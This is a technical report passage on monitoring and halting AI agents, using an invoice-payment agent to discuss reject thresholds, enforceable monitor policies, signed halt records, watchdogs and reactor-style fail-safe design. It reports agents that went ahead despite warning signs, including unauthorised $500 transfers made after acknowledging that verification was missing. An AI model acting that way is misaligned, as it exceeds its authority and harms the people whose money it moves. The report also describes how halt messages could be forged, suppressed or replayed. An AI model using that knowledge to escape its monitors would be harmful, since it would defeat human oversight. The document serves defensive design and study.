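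Under Chow's rule, an agent should be more careful when a mistake would do more harm. The agents showed no sign of this. They correctly held back in 58.5% of the tasks where acting would have changed something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 61.8% of those that only asked for information. When the warning sign appeared during the task, 74% of the failures came after the agent had seen it, so the problem was often not a lack of evidence. Two models made unauthorised $500 transfers after acknowledging that the tool for verifying them was missing.

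One possible reason is how developers score agents. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue that common benchmarks reward agents for going ahead without the information or permission they need. Many give zero both for a task the agent declines and for one it gets wrong. In terms of Chow's rule, this makes H equal to L, so an agent never gains by holding. An agent that correctly guesses a missing record number gets full marks.

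Instructions can counteract this tendency. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks with vague instructions and serious risks. Telling the agents to quit if they couldn't rule out harm or needed more information raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while lowering helpfulness by only 0.03. Simply telling them that they could quit raised safety by 0.17.

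The loss of helpfulness would probably be larger on ordinary invoices. The researchers used tasks that earlier developers had designed to expose risky behaviour, so quitting seldom blocked a harmless action. Most models also started with a helpfulness score of only about 1, which left little room for it to fall. A language model gave all the scores.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose a checkpoint that blocks the agent's next tool call without ending the task. It identifies what is missing, then asks the user, makes one limited check or hands the case to someone else. In a preliminary test on 144 scenarios, it blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions, and 75% to 92% of authorised scenarios remained usable.

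Even the lower figures could be good enough for the invoice company. Holding 50 of 200 good invoices an hour at €20 each would cost €1,000 an hour. The checkpoint would save more than that if at least one invoice in about 1,750 was harmful. But roughly one in eight harmful payments would still get through, so the company would need other checks.

### From the invoice to the judge

Now suppose the invoices are ordinary but the layer may be faulty. Let q be the probability that the layer is faulty, and n the number of actions it would judge before a person arrives to inspect it. Let r be the share of those actions that are harmful and a faulty layer would allow. Let S be the loss from halting until the person arrives. For simplicity, assume that a sound layer allows no harmful actions.

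If the agent carries on, the expected loss is qnrL. A halt costs S whether or not the layer is faulty. The company should therefore halt when qnrL > S, which means that

q > S/(nrL).

As another example, suppose the person takes an hour to arrive, so n is 200, and r is 1%. A faulty layer would allow two harmful payments, which would cost €20,000. A halt would delay 200 invoices at €20 each, so S is €4,000. The threshold is 4,000/20,000, or 0.2, so the company should halt if there is more than a one-in-five chance that the layer is faulty. Under this rule, nearly four in five halts could be false alarms, and halting would still be worth the cost.

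This threshold is consistent with the one for a single invoice. If q is 0.2 and r is 1%, the chance that any one payment is harmful and gets through is 0.002, the point at which holding became cheaper than allowing. A halt is like holding every invoice, except that a person inspects the layer instead of 200 invoices. A halt also doesn't depend on a faulty layer to choose which invoices to hold.

Denying everything would prevent the same thefts, but refusing 200 invoices at €100 each would cost about €20,000, five times as much as the halt. The halt is cheaper because halted invoices can go through normally once the layer works again, whereas somebody has to explain and resubmit each refused one.

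This advantage disappears if delay costs as much as refusal. Suppose all 200 invoices are due within the hour, and each late payment costs €100. S rises to about €20,000 and the threshold to about 1. Halting then costs as much as denying everything, and neither is better than carrying on, even if the company knows the layer is faulty. The company would do better to keep a working spare layer or get a person there sooner.

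If each delayed invoice costs €20, the threshold stays at 0.2 however soon the person arrives, because both the cost of a halt and the possible loss are proportional to n. But a halt may also have a fixed cost, such as €1,000 for calling out an engineer and restarting the agent. The threshold is then 0.25 if the engineer takes an hour and 0.7 if the engineer takes six minutes, because only 20 invoices are at risk in that time. When the engineer can arrive that quickly, it may be better to let the agent run.

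The cause of the fault matters more, because it affects r. A damaged disk might let through an occasional bad invoice, but a thief who has just added an account to the supplier list has reason to send invoices quickly. If r rises to 10%, the threshold falls to 0.02.

### When the fault affects p itself

Chow's rule takes p as given, but the decision point calculates p from data such as the supplier list. If that list contains a thief's account number, the decision point may put p at 0.001 for an invoice that pays the thief. Paying the invoice then appears to cost €10 on average, but it will cost €10,000. Stricter thresholds are unlikely to help, because a well-prepared fraudulent invoice can look as safe as the best genuine ones.

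Pattern recognition researchers have long known that the rule depends on good probabilities. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that it is optimal only when the probabilities are exact, which they never are in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes separate thresholds for different classes of data to compensate for errors in the estimates. A company could set such thresholds using past invoices if the errors followed a stable pattern. But after an invariant breaks, past invoices are a poor guide because the layer judged them using an intact file.

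A company can correct p, the layer's estimate of the probability of harm, if it has an estimate of q, the probability that the layer is faulty, from a source outside the layer. Suppose p is 0.001, which would be right if the layer were sound, but 1% of the payments a faulty layer let through would be harmful. If q is 0.5, the corrected probability is 0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0055, which is high enough to justify a hold. The company could estimate q from its records of earlier alarms. If three of the last ten fingerprint mismatches turned out to be real faults, q is about 0.3. A company that has never had a mismatch can't estimate q this way.

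### Choosing without a probability

Minimax regret is one way to choose without knowing q. Regret is the loss from a choice minus the loss the best choice would have caused in the same situation. The rule is to pick the choice whose largest possible regret is smallest. With the same illustrative losses, that choice is to halt.

| Choice | Cost if the layer is sound | Cost if it is faulty | Regret if it is sound | Regret if it is faulty | Largest regret |
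|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | €0 | €20,000 | €0 | €16,000 | €16,000 |
| Halt | €4,000 | €4,000 | €4,000 | €0 | €4,000 |
| Deny everything | €20,000 | €20,000 | €20,000 | €16,000 | €20,000 |

If the layer is faulty, halting is the best choice and costs €4,000, so carrying on has a regret of €16,000. If the layer is sound, carrying on is the best choice and costs nothing, so halting has a regret of €4,000.

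More generally, the largest regret from halting is S, and the largest regret from carrying on is nrL − S. Under the rule, halting is therefore better than carrying on when S is less than nrL/2, which is €10,000 in this example. A company that assumed q was 0.5 would make the same choice.

Critics object that worst-case rules halt too readily because they give an unlikely fault the same weight as a common one. Suppose that every working day the policy file's fingerprint fails to match because staff have updated the supplier list and forgotten to register the new version. A real fault occurs once a year. Halting at every mismatch would cost €1 million over 250 working days, while carrying on would cost €20,000.

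This company doesn't need a worst-case rule, because it can estimate q from its own records. The estimate is 1 in 250, or 0.004, well below the threshold of 0.2, so the company should carry on and fix the way staff register updates. Minimax regret is for a first mismatch, or for one so unlike earlier ones that the records don't help.

Minimax regret also takes the cost of a needless halt into account. If a halt cost €15,000 and carrying on could cost €20,000, a company that only wanted to limit its worst possible cost would halt. Under minimax regret, it would carry on, because its largest regret would be €5,000 instead of €15,000.

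The objection still has some force, because somebody has to decide how bad the worst case is. If they decide that a thief could empty the company's bank account, almost any halt looks justified. A payment limit enforced by the bank would help by capping the loss even if the whole governance layer failed.

A partial halt may also be better than a full one. Suppose half the invoices are under €500, and the company pays only those. Delaying the other 100 costs €2,000, and a faulty layer would allow about one harmful payment of up to €500. The largest regret is then €2,000, half that of a full halt. This works only if something other than the faulty decision point enforces the €500 limit, and if the thief doesn't respond by sending many small invoices.

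### What a monitor can enforce by stopping

All these calculations assume that the layer can stop the agent and that stopping it prevents the harm. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider examined what a monitor can achieve if it can only stop a program. The monitor watches each step and terminates the program just before a step that would break the rules. Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which require that nothing bad ever happens.

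Formally, the set of acceptable runs of a program is a safety property if every unacceptable run contains a point after which no continuation could make it acceptable. For example, "never pay an account that isn't on the supplier list" is a safety property, because later good behaviour can't undo a payment to an unlisted account. The monitor can prevent the violation by stopping the agent just before that payment.

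"Pay every approved invoice eventually" is not a safety property. However long an invoice has gone unpaid, the agent could still pay it tomorrow, so the violation never becomes final. Stopping the agent would only ensure the invoice stayed unpaid. Schneider gives the similar example of a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else before providing the service, but it can't make the seller provide it.

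Even some safety properties cannot be enforced by halting the agent. One example is "Cancel the fraudulent payment before four." The violation becomes final when the bank releases the money, and the monitor can stop only the agent. It cannot delay the deadline or stop the bank from paying.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) made the distinction between actions that a monitor can control and those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock, part of the theory. A monitor can enforce a rule that nobody may log in for three minutes after a failure, because it can block the login. It can't enforce a rule that every request must lead to a delivery within three minutes, because stopping the program doesn't produce a delivery.

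Schneider's result also requires that the monitor sees every relevant step and that the program can't tamper with it. The theory doesn't address whether stopping is acceptable. Forbidding more actions never violates a safety property, so a monitor that stopped every program before its first step would enforce all the rules that stopping can enforce, but an invoice agent under that monitor would never pay anybody. Schneider acknowledges that overly strict rules can have serious drawbacks, but the theory has no equivalent of S, the loss from a halt.

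*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026), which applies this line of work to AI agents, treats a rule as a strong candidate for enforcement while an agent runs only if the business can tolerate the intervention. The agent's proposed action must also be visible in advance, the rule must be clear enough to apply, and reviewing the action afterward must be too late to help.

### Monitors that can withhold or add actions

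A governance layer can usually do more than stop the agent. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) compares four kinds of monitor, each resembling part of what a governance layer does.

| Monitor | What it can do | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation automaton | Stop the program | Halt the agent |
| Suppression automaton | Stop the program or drop an action | Deny one payment |
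| Insertion automaton | Stop the program or add an action | Cancel a queued payment |
| Edit automaton | Stop the program, drop actions or add them | Hold a payment and release it later |

Dropping a single action can avoid damage that stopping the whole program would cause. In one of their examples, every program acquires a resource, uses it up to twice and then releases it. A new rule allows only one use. A truncation automaton, which enforces rules by stopping the program, would leave the resource locked if it stopped the program at the second use. A suppression automaton can drop the second use and let the program go on to release the resource. Similarly, an invoice agent that locks a supplier's record while it makes a payment could leave the record locked if the governance layer halted it halfway.

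The extra powers make less difference if the monitor has to let each acceptable action through before the program attempts the next. If the program may also attempt actions in any order, Ligatti and colleagues prove that all four monitors can enforce the safety properties and no others. They cannot enforce a rule that a run could break now but satisfy later. The monitor would have to alter the run now in case the program stopped there, but if the program then complied, the monitor would have interfered with a legitimate run.

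The result changes if the monitor is an edit automaton, which can withhold actions and release them later. It can enforce any property of individual runs, provided that each run is finite. It withholds every action until the sequence so far satisfies the rule, then releases the actions in order. In the paper's example, a customer at a market may take apples before or after paying for them. The monitor releases both actions together once it has seen a payment that matches the apples taken. The invoice company could similarly hold a payment until the warehouse confirmed that the goods had arrived.

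The result assumes that a delayed action is as good as an immediate one. That may be true of paying a routine invoice, but cancelling the fraudulent payment at ten past four would be useless. Withholding an action also fails if the agent needs the action's result, such as a confirmation number from the bank, before it can continue. The monitor must also be able to carry out any action it adds. Ligatti and colleagues note that it may lack the necessary passwords or secret keys. For example, a layer without access to the bank couldn't cancel a payment itself.

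Like Schneider, they assume that the monitor is intact. The theorems therefore apply to a sound layer that cannot determine whether an invoice is legitimate, but not to a layer that may itself be faulty. An edit automaton's extra powers become dangerous if it is corrupted, because it could add a payment to a thief. A corrupted monitor that can only stop the agent could delay payments or fail to prevent a theft, but it could never make a payment itself. A company that wants a reliable halt should therefore put it in a separate component that can only stop the agent.

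## What a signed halt decision contains and proves

An attacker can imitate the component that halts the agent. If the enforcement point obeys any message containing the word "halt", anyone on the company's network can stop supplier payments by sending one. In the earlier example, an hour's delay cost the company €4,000.

Hiding a genuine halt can do more damage. Suppose the layer discovers the altered policy file after payment 60, and an intruder deletes the halt message before it reaches the enforcement point. The agent then keeps making payments under the altered policy. An intruder who is too late to delete the message could edit the record afterwards to give the cause as "scheduled maintenance". Nobody would then have a reason to review the twelve payments made since the last good check.

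A digital signature protects against forgery and alteration. The signer computes it from the message and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If someone changes a single character, the check fails. But the company can't use signatures to detect messages that never arrived, so it needs another way to do that.

### How the internet signs "revoked" and "no such name"

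A certificate is a digital document in which an issuer vouches that a public key belongs to a particular website or organisation. The issuer can revoke it early, for instance if someone steals the matching private key. The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) lets a program ask a server, called a responder, whether a certificate has been revoked. *X.509 Internet Public Key Infrastructure Online Certificate Status Protocol* (Santesson, Myers and colleagues, 2013) defines three signed answers: good, revoked and unknown. "Unknown" usually means that the responder doesn't handle certificates from the issuer named in the request.

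An OCSP responder signs its answer when it doesn't recognise a certificate, but it can also return an error, which is unsigned. The closest thing OCSP has to a halt is the error internalError, which means that the responder has reached an inconsistent internal state and that the program should try again, perhaps with another responder.

An attacker who has stolen a website's private key and can interfere with the network can exploit this. The attacker can't forge "good", but can replace "revoked" with an unsigned error or discard the reply. A program that continues on error then accepts the revoked certificate, so the signature on "revoked" gives no protection. A program that stops on error avoids this problem, but the attacker can keep it from working by sending false errors, an attack that Santesson and colleagues acknowledge.

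Signing the errors would solve only part of the problem, because the attacker could still discard them. Producing signatures would also slow a responder down and make it easier to overwhelm with requests. For the invoice agent, the enforcement point should therefore never treat silence or an unverified error as permission to pay. A signature on the halt helps people work out whether the layer halted or somebody interfered with its messages.

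The domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into network addresses, needs a trustworthy way to give a negative answer. When a DNS server can't find a name, it returns the status NXDOMAIN. That status can't be trusted because it sits in an unsigned part of the message, as Gieben points out in a draft on DNSSEC, the security extensions for DNS. DNSSEC therefore adds signed evidence of absence. *DNS Security Introduction and Requirements* (Arends, 2005) lists this among DNSSEC's services.

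DNSSEC signs the gaps between real names, since nobody could sign a separate denial in advance for every name a user might invent. If a signed record lists "payroll" as the next name after "invoices", then "orders" doesn't exist, because it would come between them. According to the RFC Editor's *Authenticated Denial of Existence in the DNS*, a background guide, a negative reply usually includes up to two of these records, or three in a later version of the scheme. A program that receives them can tell that the name doesn't exist, rather than that a reply was lost.

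If the layer numbers its signed records, a gap in the numbers can also expose a missing halt. If the log goes from 82 to 84, somebody has removed record 83. But a halt is often the last record, because the agent stops afterwards. Deleting the last record leaves no gap, so numbering alone can't expose every missing halt.

### Computers that stop before a mistake escapes

Research on fault-tolerant computers dealt with reliable halting long before AI agents. Schlichting and Schneider (1983), in *Fail-Stop Processors*, described a processor that halts automatically after any internal failure, before the effects of that failure become visible. A year later, Schneider, in *Byzantine Generals in Action*, set out three properties that such a processor needs:

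- It halts instead of producing a wrong result that other processors could see.
- Any other processor can detect that it has halted.
- Part of its storage survives the failure, and other processors can still read it.

For the invoice agent, the surviving storage would hold the list of payments already made, so that whoever takes over doesn't pay them again.

Real processors don't have these properties, so Schneider built an approximation out of ordinary ones. To tolerate one failure, two processors run the same program and three others each keep a copy of the storage. Whenever the program saves a result, the storage processors compare the two requests. If the requests differ, or only one arrives, they save nothing, record that the program has failed, and send "halt" to both copies of the program.

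A processor running the program halts only if at least two storage processors send "halt", so one faulty storage processor can't stop the program with a forged halt. In general, tolerating k failures takes k + 1 processors for the program and 2k + 1 for storage, and the program stops when k + 1 storage processors send "halt". For one failure, two copies of the program are enough to reveal a disagreement, but storage needs three so that readers can take the majority value.

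In this design, other machines detect the failure and keep the record, so the broken part doesn't have to report it. But Schneider points out that a finite amount of hardware can never be completely fault-tolerant, because enough failures could disable all the error detection.

A fail-signal process also announces its failure. Two replicas check each other's results, and if they disagree, the pair sends out a signed failure notice that anyone can verify. If the company used two decision points, as suggested earlier, the enforcement point would pay only when both had signed an approval, and either could issue the failure notice. A faulty decision point might then cause a needless halt, but it couldn't approve a payment alone.

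### A halt record for the invoice agent

Suppose the agent starts at 9 a.m. and makes a payment every 18 seconds. It makes payment 60 at 9:18 a.m., and the layer then finds that the policy file has changed. A useful halt record would contain these fields.

| Field | Entry in this case |
|---|---|
| Event identifier | Halt 17 |
| Time | 9.18 a.m., 7 October 2026 |
| Cause | Policy hash mismatch; last successful check at 9.14 |
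| Policy in force | Hash of the file found, and hash of the approved file |
| Action trace | Hash of the latest log entry |
| Last completed action | Payment 60, confirmed by the bank |
| Scope | Everything this agent does, except cancellations authorised in advance |
| Expiry or latch | Latched until a principal resets it |
| Signer | Identifier of the halt component's key |

The record needs both policy hashes. With only the approved hash, a reader might think the right policy had been in force all morning. With both, an outsider can hash a copy of the altered file and confirm the mismatch. This works only if an engineer saves the altered file before replacing it, which is easy to forget when 140 invoices are waiting.

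The log is a hash chain, so the hash of its latest entry covers all sixty payments. If someone later removed payment 52, the log would no longer match the halt record.

The last completed action matters most at the restart. If the agent was still waiting for the bank to confirm a payment it had sent, the record should list that payment separately as uncertain, because repeating it could pay the supplier twice and skipping it could leave the supplier unpaid.

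The scope should also state what the halt doesn't affect. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026) proposes a format for evidence about AI agents' decisions in which every record lists both what it covers and what it doesn't. Here, the second list would include payments already in the bank's queue, since someone reading "all payments halted" might otherwise assume that the bank had stopped processing them.

Whether a halt should expire depends on its cause. If the supplier database is down, the halt could end automatically once the database has passed several checks. If a policy file has been altered, someone has to restore it, so the halt should last until a person resets it. That reset needs its own record, such as the Accountability Proof Block, which a person signs to resolve a halt.

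Hashes don't make the record confidential. Abak warns that someone can test guesses against a hash if the content is easy to guess. An outsider with the hash of a single payment could try likely suppliers and amounts until one matched. The company should therefore restrict who sees such hashes, or mix a secret random value into each payment before computing its hash.

### Signing and checking the record

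Two programs can write the same halt record with different spacing or field order, which produces different hashes. RFC 8785, an internet specification for JSON (a common text format for data), avoids this by defining one canonical form, with sorted field names, no unnecessary spaces and a single way to write each number.

AIREP also rejects any record in which a field name appears twice. If a halt record contained two scope fields naming different agents, the enforcement point's software might read the first and the auditor's the last. Both could then verify the same signature but identify different agents as the one that had to stop.

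AIREP next removes the fields for the record's own hash and signature, and puts the rest into canonical form, C. It then computes

h = SHA256(label₁ ‖ newline ‖ C)

and signs

label₂ ‖ newline ‖ "ed25519" ‖ newline ‖ h,

where Ed25519 is the signature algorithm. The labels give the protocol version, the type of record, and whether the step is hashing or signing. They prevent an attacker from passing off a signature on one type of record as a signature on another. The verifier takes the algorithm and public key from its own settings, so nobody can switch it to a weaker algorithm by editing the record.

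When an independent programmer wrote software for an older version of AIREP, the specification turned out to allow more than one plausible reading of which bytes to sign. Signatures based on all but one of those readings failed verification. If a halt component made the same kind of mistake, its genuine halts would also fail verification and look like forgeries.

Before a program accepts an OCSP answer, it has to confirm that the answer concerns the right certificate, that the signature is valid, that the signer has the authority to give it, and that it is recent enough. An enforcement point can adapt those checks to a halt:

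1. Put the record into canonical form, recompute the hash and verify the signature.
2. Confirm that the company has authorised this key to issue halts and hasn't revoked it.
3. Confirm that the scope includes this agent.
4. Compare the event identifier with those of earlier halts.
5. Compare the time with its own clock.

The identifier protects against replay. An attacker could copy Monday's genuine halt and send it again on Thursday, and the signature would still be valid. The enforcement point should recognise from the identifier that a principal has already resolved that halt, and ignore the copy. If a halt arrives late with a new identifier, the enforcement point should probably obey it, because the network may have delayed it and the problem behind it may still exist. The enforcement point should reject an approval that arrives late. Santesson and colleagues describe how an attacker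 can replay an old "good" answer after the issuer has revoked the certificate.

The enforcement point also needs a rule for halts that fail verification. Ignoring them would let an attacker suppress a genuine halt by damaging one character, while obeying them would let anyone stop the agent. A better rule is to pause the next payment for a few seconds, ask the halt component for a fresh signed status, and stop the agent if no valid reply arrives. Somebody who can block messages could still stop the agent, but anyone who chooses a fail-closed layer has already accepted that risk.

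To detect deleted records, AIREP uses a witness, an independent party that signs a statement of the log's length, its latest hash and the time. The witness needs its own key, but one person can hold two keys, so the verifier must also have decided to accept the witness as a separate party. If the witness signs only at 9 and 10 o'clock, an intruder could delete the 9.18 halt at 9.30 without contradicting either statement. The layer should therefore send every halt to the witness immediately.

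### Can existing receipts record "undecided"?

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) specifies what a governance layer must do, including the receipts it must sign. The table compares AARM with AIREP and two formats from earlier sections: the AgentBound framework from *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* and the certificate from *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*.

| Format | Possible decisions | Can it record an undecided outcome? | Signature |
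|---|---|---|---|
| AARM | Allow, deny, modify, step up to a person, defer | Yes, for one action | Required |
| AgentBound | Permit, review, deny | No | Agent and governance service both sign |
| AIREP | Release, block, defer, redact, escalate to a human, kill | Partly, through defer | Required for proof of authorship |
| Proof-Carrying Agent Actions | Allow, simulate first, require approval, block | Named as an option, but absent from the tests | Optional |

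AARM comes closest. Its layer must defer an action when a rule needs information that the session doesn't yet contain, or when two rules of equal priority conflict. The receipt must include the reason for the deferral, and a later receipt must record how the deferral ended. Both receipts must be verifiable offline.

A long outage would still fill the log with denials. AARM limits the number of deferred actions, and the layer must deny further actions beyond that limit. A deferred action that times out also becomes a denial by default. If the limit were 20 and the supplier database failed, the layer would defer the first 20 invoices and deny the next ones while the queue was full. The first 20 would eventually become denials too. Someone could still find the original cause in the deferral receipts.

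AgentBound's receipts record the policy and the separate judgment of each authority the framework consults. This makes them good evidence for ordinary decisions, but they have no category for a halt, so the service would have to file it under review or deny. The agent must also sign each receipt before the service countersigns it. An agent that had crashed or was under an attacker's control might never sign, leaving no valid record of the halt, so a halt record should not depend on the process being halted.

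In AIREP, "defer" passes the matter to a person, so it resembles "hold". "Kill" orders an active process to stop, and the record must include a basis. A company could combine "kill" with a basis such as "policy hash mismatch" to produce something close to a signed halt. It would have to add the policy hashes itself, because AIREP doesn't require a record to identify the exact policy version.

AIREP is also experimental. One outside developer has written software that produces records and another has written software that checks them, but for different versions. The checking software matched the expected results in 17 of 18 cases. In the other case, a record had been signed with a revoked key. The expected result for its signature was "pass", but the software reported that it hadn't evaluated the signature because the revoked key had already determined the outcome. Abak attributes the difference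 to a mistake in the expected results, which should have listed the signature as not checked.

The 96 test cases in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* consist of 24 actions to allow, 20 to simulate first, 28 that need approval and 24 to block, with no deferrals. The paper's idea of a non-execution proof is still useful for invoice 61. When the layer blocks or pauses an action, or the agent abandons it, the system still produces a complete record, so an unpaid invoice doesn't look like a missing log entry.

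### When the layer cannot sign

All of this assumes that the layer can still produce a trustworthy signature. AARM and AgentBound both assume that nobody has compromised the governance system or its keys. These assumptions may not hold when a layer halts because something is wrong with it, since its server may have crashed or an intruder may have copied its key.

A separate watchdog can sign the halt instead. The decision point sends it a message every few seconds, and the watchdog issues a signed halt when the messages stop. There is a precedent in OCSP, where a certificate's issuer can authorise another party to sign status responses with a different key. The company should authorise the watchdog's key for halts only, so that anyone who stole it couldn't approve payments.

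The watchdog can detect that the messages have stopped but not why, so it may treat a slow network as a dead server. Schneider warns that systems relying on timeouts need synchronised clocks, since two processors might otherwise reach different conclusions about whether a third has halted. That could be disastrous if the third is still running. For example, a second invoice agent that took over too early might pay the same suppliers again. The watchdog should therefore confirm that the first agent has lost access to the bank before anyone starts a replacement.

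The company could also sign a halt notice in advance and store it at the enforcement point, which would act on it when the layer failed. DNSSEC takes a similar approach, which Gieben describes as "first sign, then load", although its servers may also sign answers as they go. Signing in advance means the company can keep the private key offline, where an intruder in the layer can't reach it. In a fail-signal pair, each decision point could hold a notice that its partner had signed earlier, so it would already have the partner's signature if the partner later went wrong.

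A notice signed on Monday can't include the cause of a failure on Thursday or the last payment made before it. The notice can only order a stop, so somebody has to add the details later under another signature. Anyone who steals the notice can also use it, so each notice needs its own identifier and an expiry date.

Short-lived permits reverse the arrangement. The enforcement point makes payments only while it holds a fresh signed permit, and it stops if no new permit arrives. An attacker therefore cannot keep the agent running by blocking messages. Some industrial machines similarly treat a loss of power as a stop signal.

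AgentBound already has something similar for agents that run on a schedule. The owner's long-term authorisation lets the system issue a short-lived permit for each run, but can't itself be used to act. Each permit includes the hash of the owner's current rules. Errico also recommends keeping credentials as short-lived as possible, though AARM doesn't require this.

Suppose each permit lasts 65 seconds and the layer sends a new one every 20 seconds. If the layer fails, the agent can make at most four more payments, compared with about 33 if permits lasted ten minutes. The agent stops needlessly only if three permits in a row go missing. If the network lost 1% of permits at random, this would happen about once in a million permits, or roughly every 700 eight-hour days. Real losses come in clusters, because a broken network switch loses every permit, so needless stops would be more frequent.

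Permits stop the agent without recording why, and anyone who steals the signing key could keep issuing them. The invoice company would do best to use permits to stop the agent and a watchdog to record the halt, with separate keys on separate machines. Pre-signed notices are more useful where the enforcement point often loses its connection and can't receive frequent permits.

A stolen key also makes old records unreliable, because the thief can backdate a false halt to before the theft. Under AIREP, once the company revokes a key, no record signed with it counts as authenticated, whatever its date, so genuine halts lose that status too. To defend them later, the company needs independent evidence of when each one existed, which is another reason to send halts to an outside party immediately. Revoking the key shouldn't release a halt that is still in force, or an intruder could restart the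 agent by getting the company to revoke the key.

### From a signed halt to a stopped agent

A valid signature on halt 17 proves that someone with the halt component's key signed exactly this record. If the company has kept the key safe, the record came from that component and nobody has changed it since.

A signed halt decision doesn't prove that the agent stopped. AIREP uses separate records for a decision, the delivery of the resulting instruction, its execution and the observed effect, because none of these guarantees the next. For halt 17, the halt component could report sending the order at 9.18, the enforcement point could report receiving it, and the server running the agent could report ending the process. All three reports could carry valid signatures while a second copy of the agent kept paying suppliers from another server. A new payment from the agent at 9.25 on the bank's statement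 would show that the halt had failed. The statement is better evidence than the reports because the bank is independent of the system that carried out the halt.

The signature also doesn't prove that halting was right. A failing disk could make the halt component misread an intact policy file and sign a record that gives a false cause. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* includes a test that separates the quality of decisions from the integrity of records. When the developer removed the integrity component, the system still chose the expected response in all 96 cases, but none of its records had a stable fingerprint any more. The developer hasn't published the cases, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

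An investigator can use the saved policy file to confirm that it had changed, but somebody has to ask the accounts department whether a thief changed it or staff made another unregistered update.

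## Safe-state shutdown in industrial control systems

Engineers often design dangerous machinery to stop when its power supply fails. They call this de-energise-to-trip, where a trip is an automatic shutdown. The invoice agent's short-lived permits work the same way, because the agent stops when no fresh permit arrives. Nuclear reactors are a good example, partly because stopping a reactor doesn't immediately make it safe.

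### How a reactor trips

A nuclear reactor produces heat through a chain reaction in its fuel. Control rods absorb the neutrons that sustain the reaction, so the reaction stops when the rods drop into the core. The *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, a training text from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes a common type of American reactor in which electrical mechanisms hold the rods up.

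Suppose the pressure in the cooling system rises too high. Four sensors measure it, and the trip happens in these steps:

1. Each sensor sends its reading to a bistable, an electronic switch with a preset limit (2,385 pounds per square inch in the manual's example). Below the limit, the bistable supplies power to relays in two separate sets of logic circuits, called train A and train B.
2. The relays hold contacts closed, and current flows through the contacts to a coil in each train. Each coil keeps a circuit breaker closed for as long as it has power.
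3. One reading reaches the limit. Its bistable switches off and its contacts open, but the current still has another path to the coils.
4. A second reading reaches the limit. No path remains, and the coils lose power.
5. The breakers open, the rod mechanisms lose power, and the rods fall into the core.

To shut the reactor down, each stage cuts power to the next instead of sending a stop command, so a failed power supply has the same effect as a high reading. The two breakers are in series, so opening either one drops all the rods, and train A can shut the reactor down even if train B has failed. By contrast, a governance layer that halts an agent by sending it a message needs a working server, a working network and an agent that acts on the message.

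US federal regulations require a nuclear reactor's protection system to "fail into a safe state" or into another state that the designers have shown to be acceptable (10 CFR Part 50, Appendix A, Criterion 23). This requirement applies when the system is disconnected, loses power or compressed air, or is exposed to harsh conditions such as fire and steam.

The rule allows other acceptable states because cutting the power doesn't make all equipment safe. A power cut can drop a control rod, but the same protection system also starts emergency equipment such as pumps, which need power to run. It starts them by energising relays.

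A tripped reactor still needs cooling, because the products of the chain reaction keep releasing heat after the reaction stops. Criterion 34 therefore requires a system to remove this heat, and Criterion 17 requires on-site power supplies, including batteries, and two independent circuits from the grid. Similarly, the invoice company can't cut every connection to the bank at 3.40 p.m., because somebody needs one to cancel the fraudulent payment.

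### Why protection is separate from control

A reactor's control system keeps the plant running at the desired power, and its protection system acts when a measurement passes a limit. Criterion 24 requires the two systems to be separate enough that the failure of any single control component does not impair the protection system.

A control fault may cause the emergency that the protection system has to stop. Suppose both systems relied on one pressure sensor, and it stuck at a low reading. The control system would keep raising the pressure, and the protection system would not trip. The invoice company makes the same mistake if the agent and the decision point both look up account numbers in one supplier list, because a false entry would mislead both.

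Complete separation is expensive, and Westinghouse reactors use some protection sensors for control too. The signals pass through isolation amplifiers, which prevent a short circuit on the control side from affecting the protection side. No signal returns to the protection equipment. If a failed protection sensor upsets the plant, the remaining channels must still be able to trip the reactor after one more independent failure. A company could apply the same one-way rule to its halt component by letting the component read the agent's log but giving the agent no way to write to the component.

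The protection system seldom has to act, but safety depends heavily on it. According to the NRC manual, its failure contributes to only 6.3% of the estimated risk of core damage at the Surry nuclear plant in Virginia. If the system never worked, that risk would be about 1,300 times higher.

Testing creates another danger, because technicians have to disable part of the protection while the reactor runs. Before they test one of the four pressure channels, they put it in the tripped position, so that any one of the other three can trip the reactor. The reactor therefore trips more readily during the test. To test a breaker, they close a bypass breaker that carries the current around it. If anyone tries to close the bypass breakers for both trains at once, an interlock opens both bypass breakers, so nobody can disable both trains by mistake.

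Governance layers need a similar restriction for maintenance. An engineer who switches off the account check to update it should not also be able to switch off the payment limit.

### Voting between channels

The pressure trip uses two-out-of-four voting, in which any two of four channels can shut the reactor down. A channel is a sensor together with the electronics that turn its reading into a vote. Engineers use voting because a channel can fail in two ways. A dangerous failure prevents it from voting for a trip when one is needed, and a safe failure makes it vote for a trip when nothing is wrong.

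In a two-channel shutdown system, the voting rule determines whether one faulty channel can cause a spurious trip or block a needed one. Under one-out-of-two voting, either channel can trip the system, so a single false vote causes a spurious trip, but a needed trip fails only if both channels have failed dangerously. Under two-out-of-two voting, both channels must vote to trip, so spurious trips are rare, but a single dangerous failure disables the protection. Two-out-of-three voting adds a third channel and tolerates one failure of either kind.

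In *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, Lundteigen and Rausand derive formulas for how often each arrangement fails to trip when it should. In these formulas, λ is the hourly rate of dangerous failures that nobody notices until the next test, and τ is the number of hours between tests. The formulas assume that the channels are identical, fail independently and are tested at the same time, and that every fault is found and repaired at each test.

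A channel that has just passed its test is working. After t hours, the probability that it has failed is about λt, provided this is small. The probabilities for the four arrangements follow from that:

- One-out-of-one fails if its only channel has failed, with probability λt. This rises steadily from zero to λτ, so the average is λτ/2.
- One-out-of-two fails if both channels have failed, with probability (λt)². The average over the interval is (λτ)²/3.
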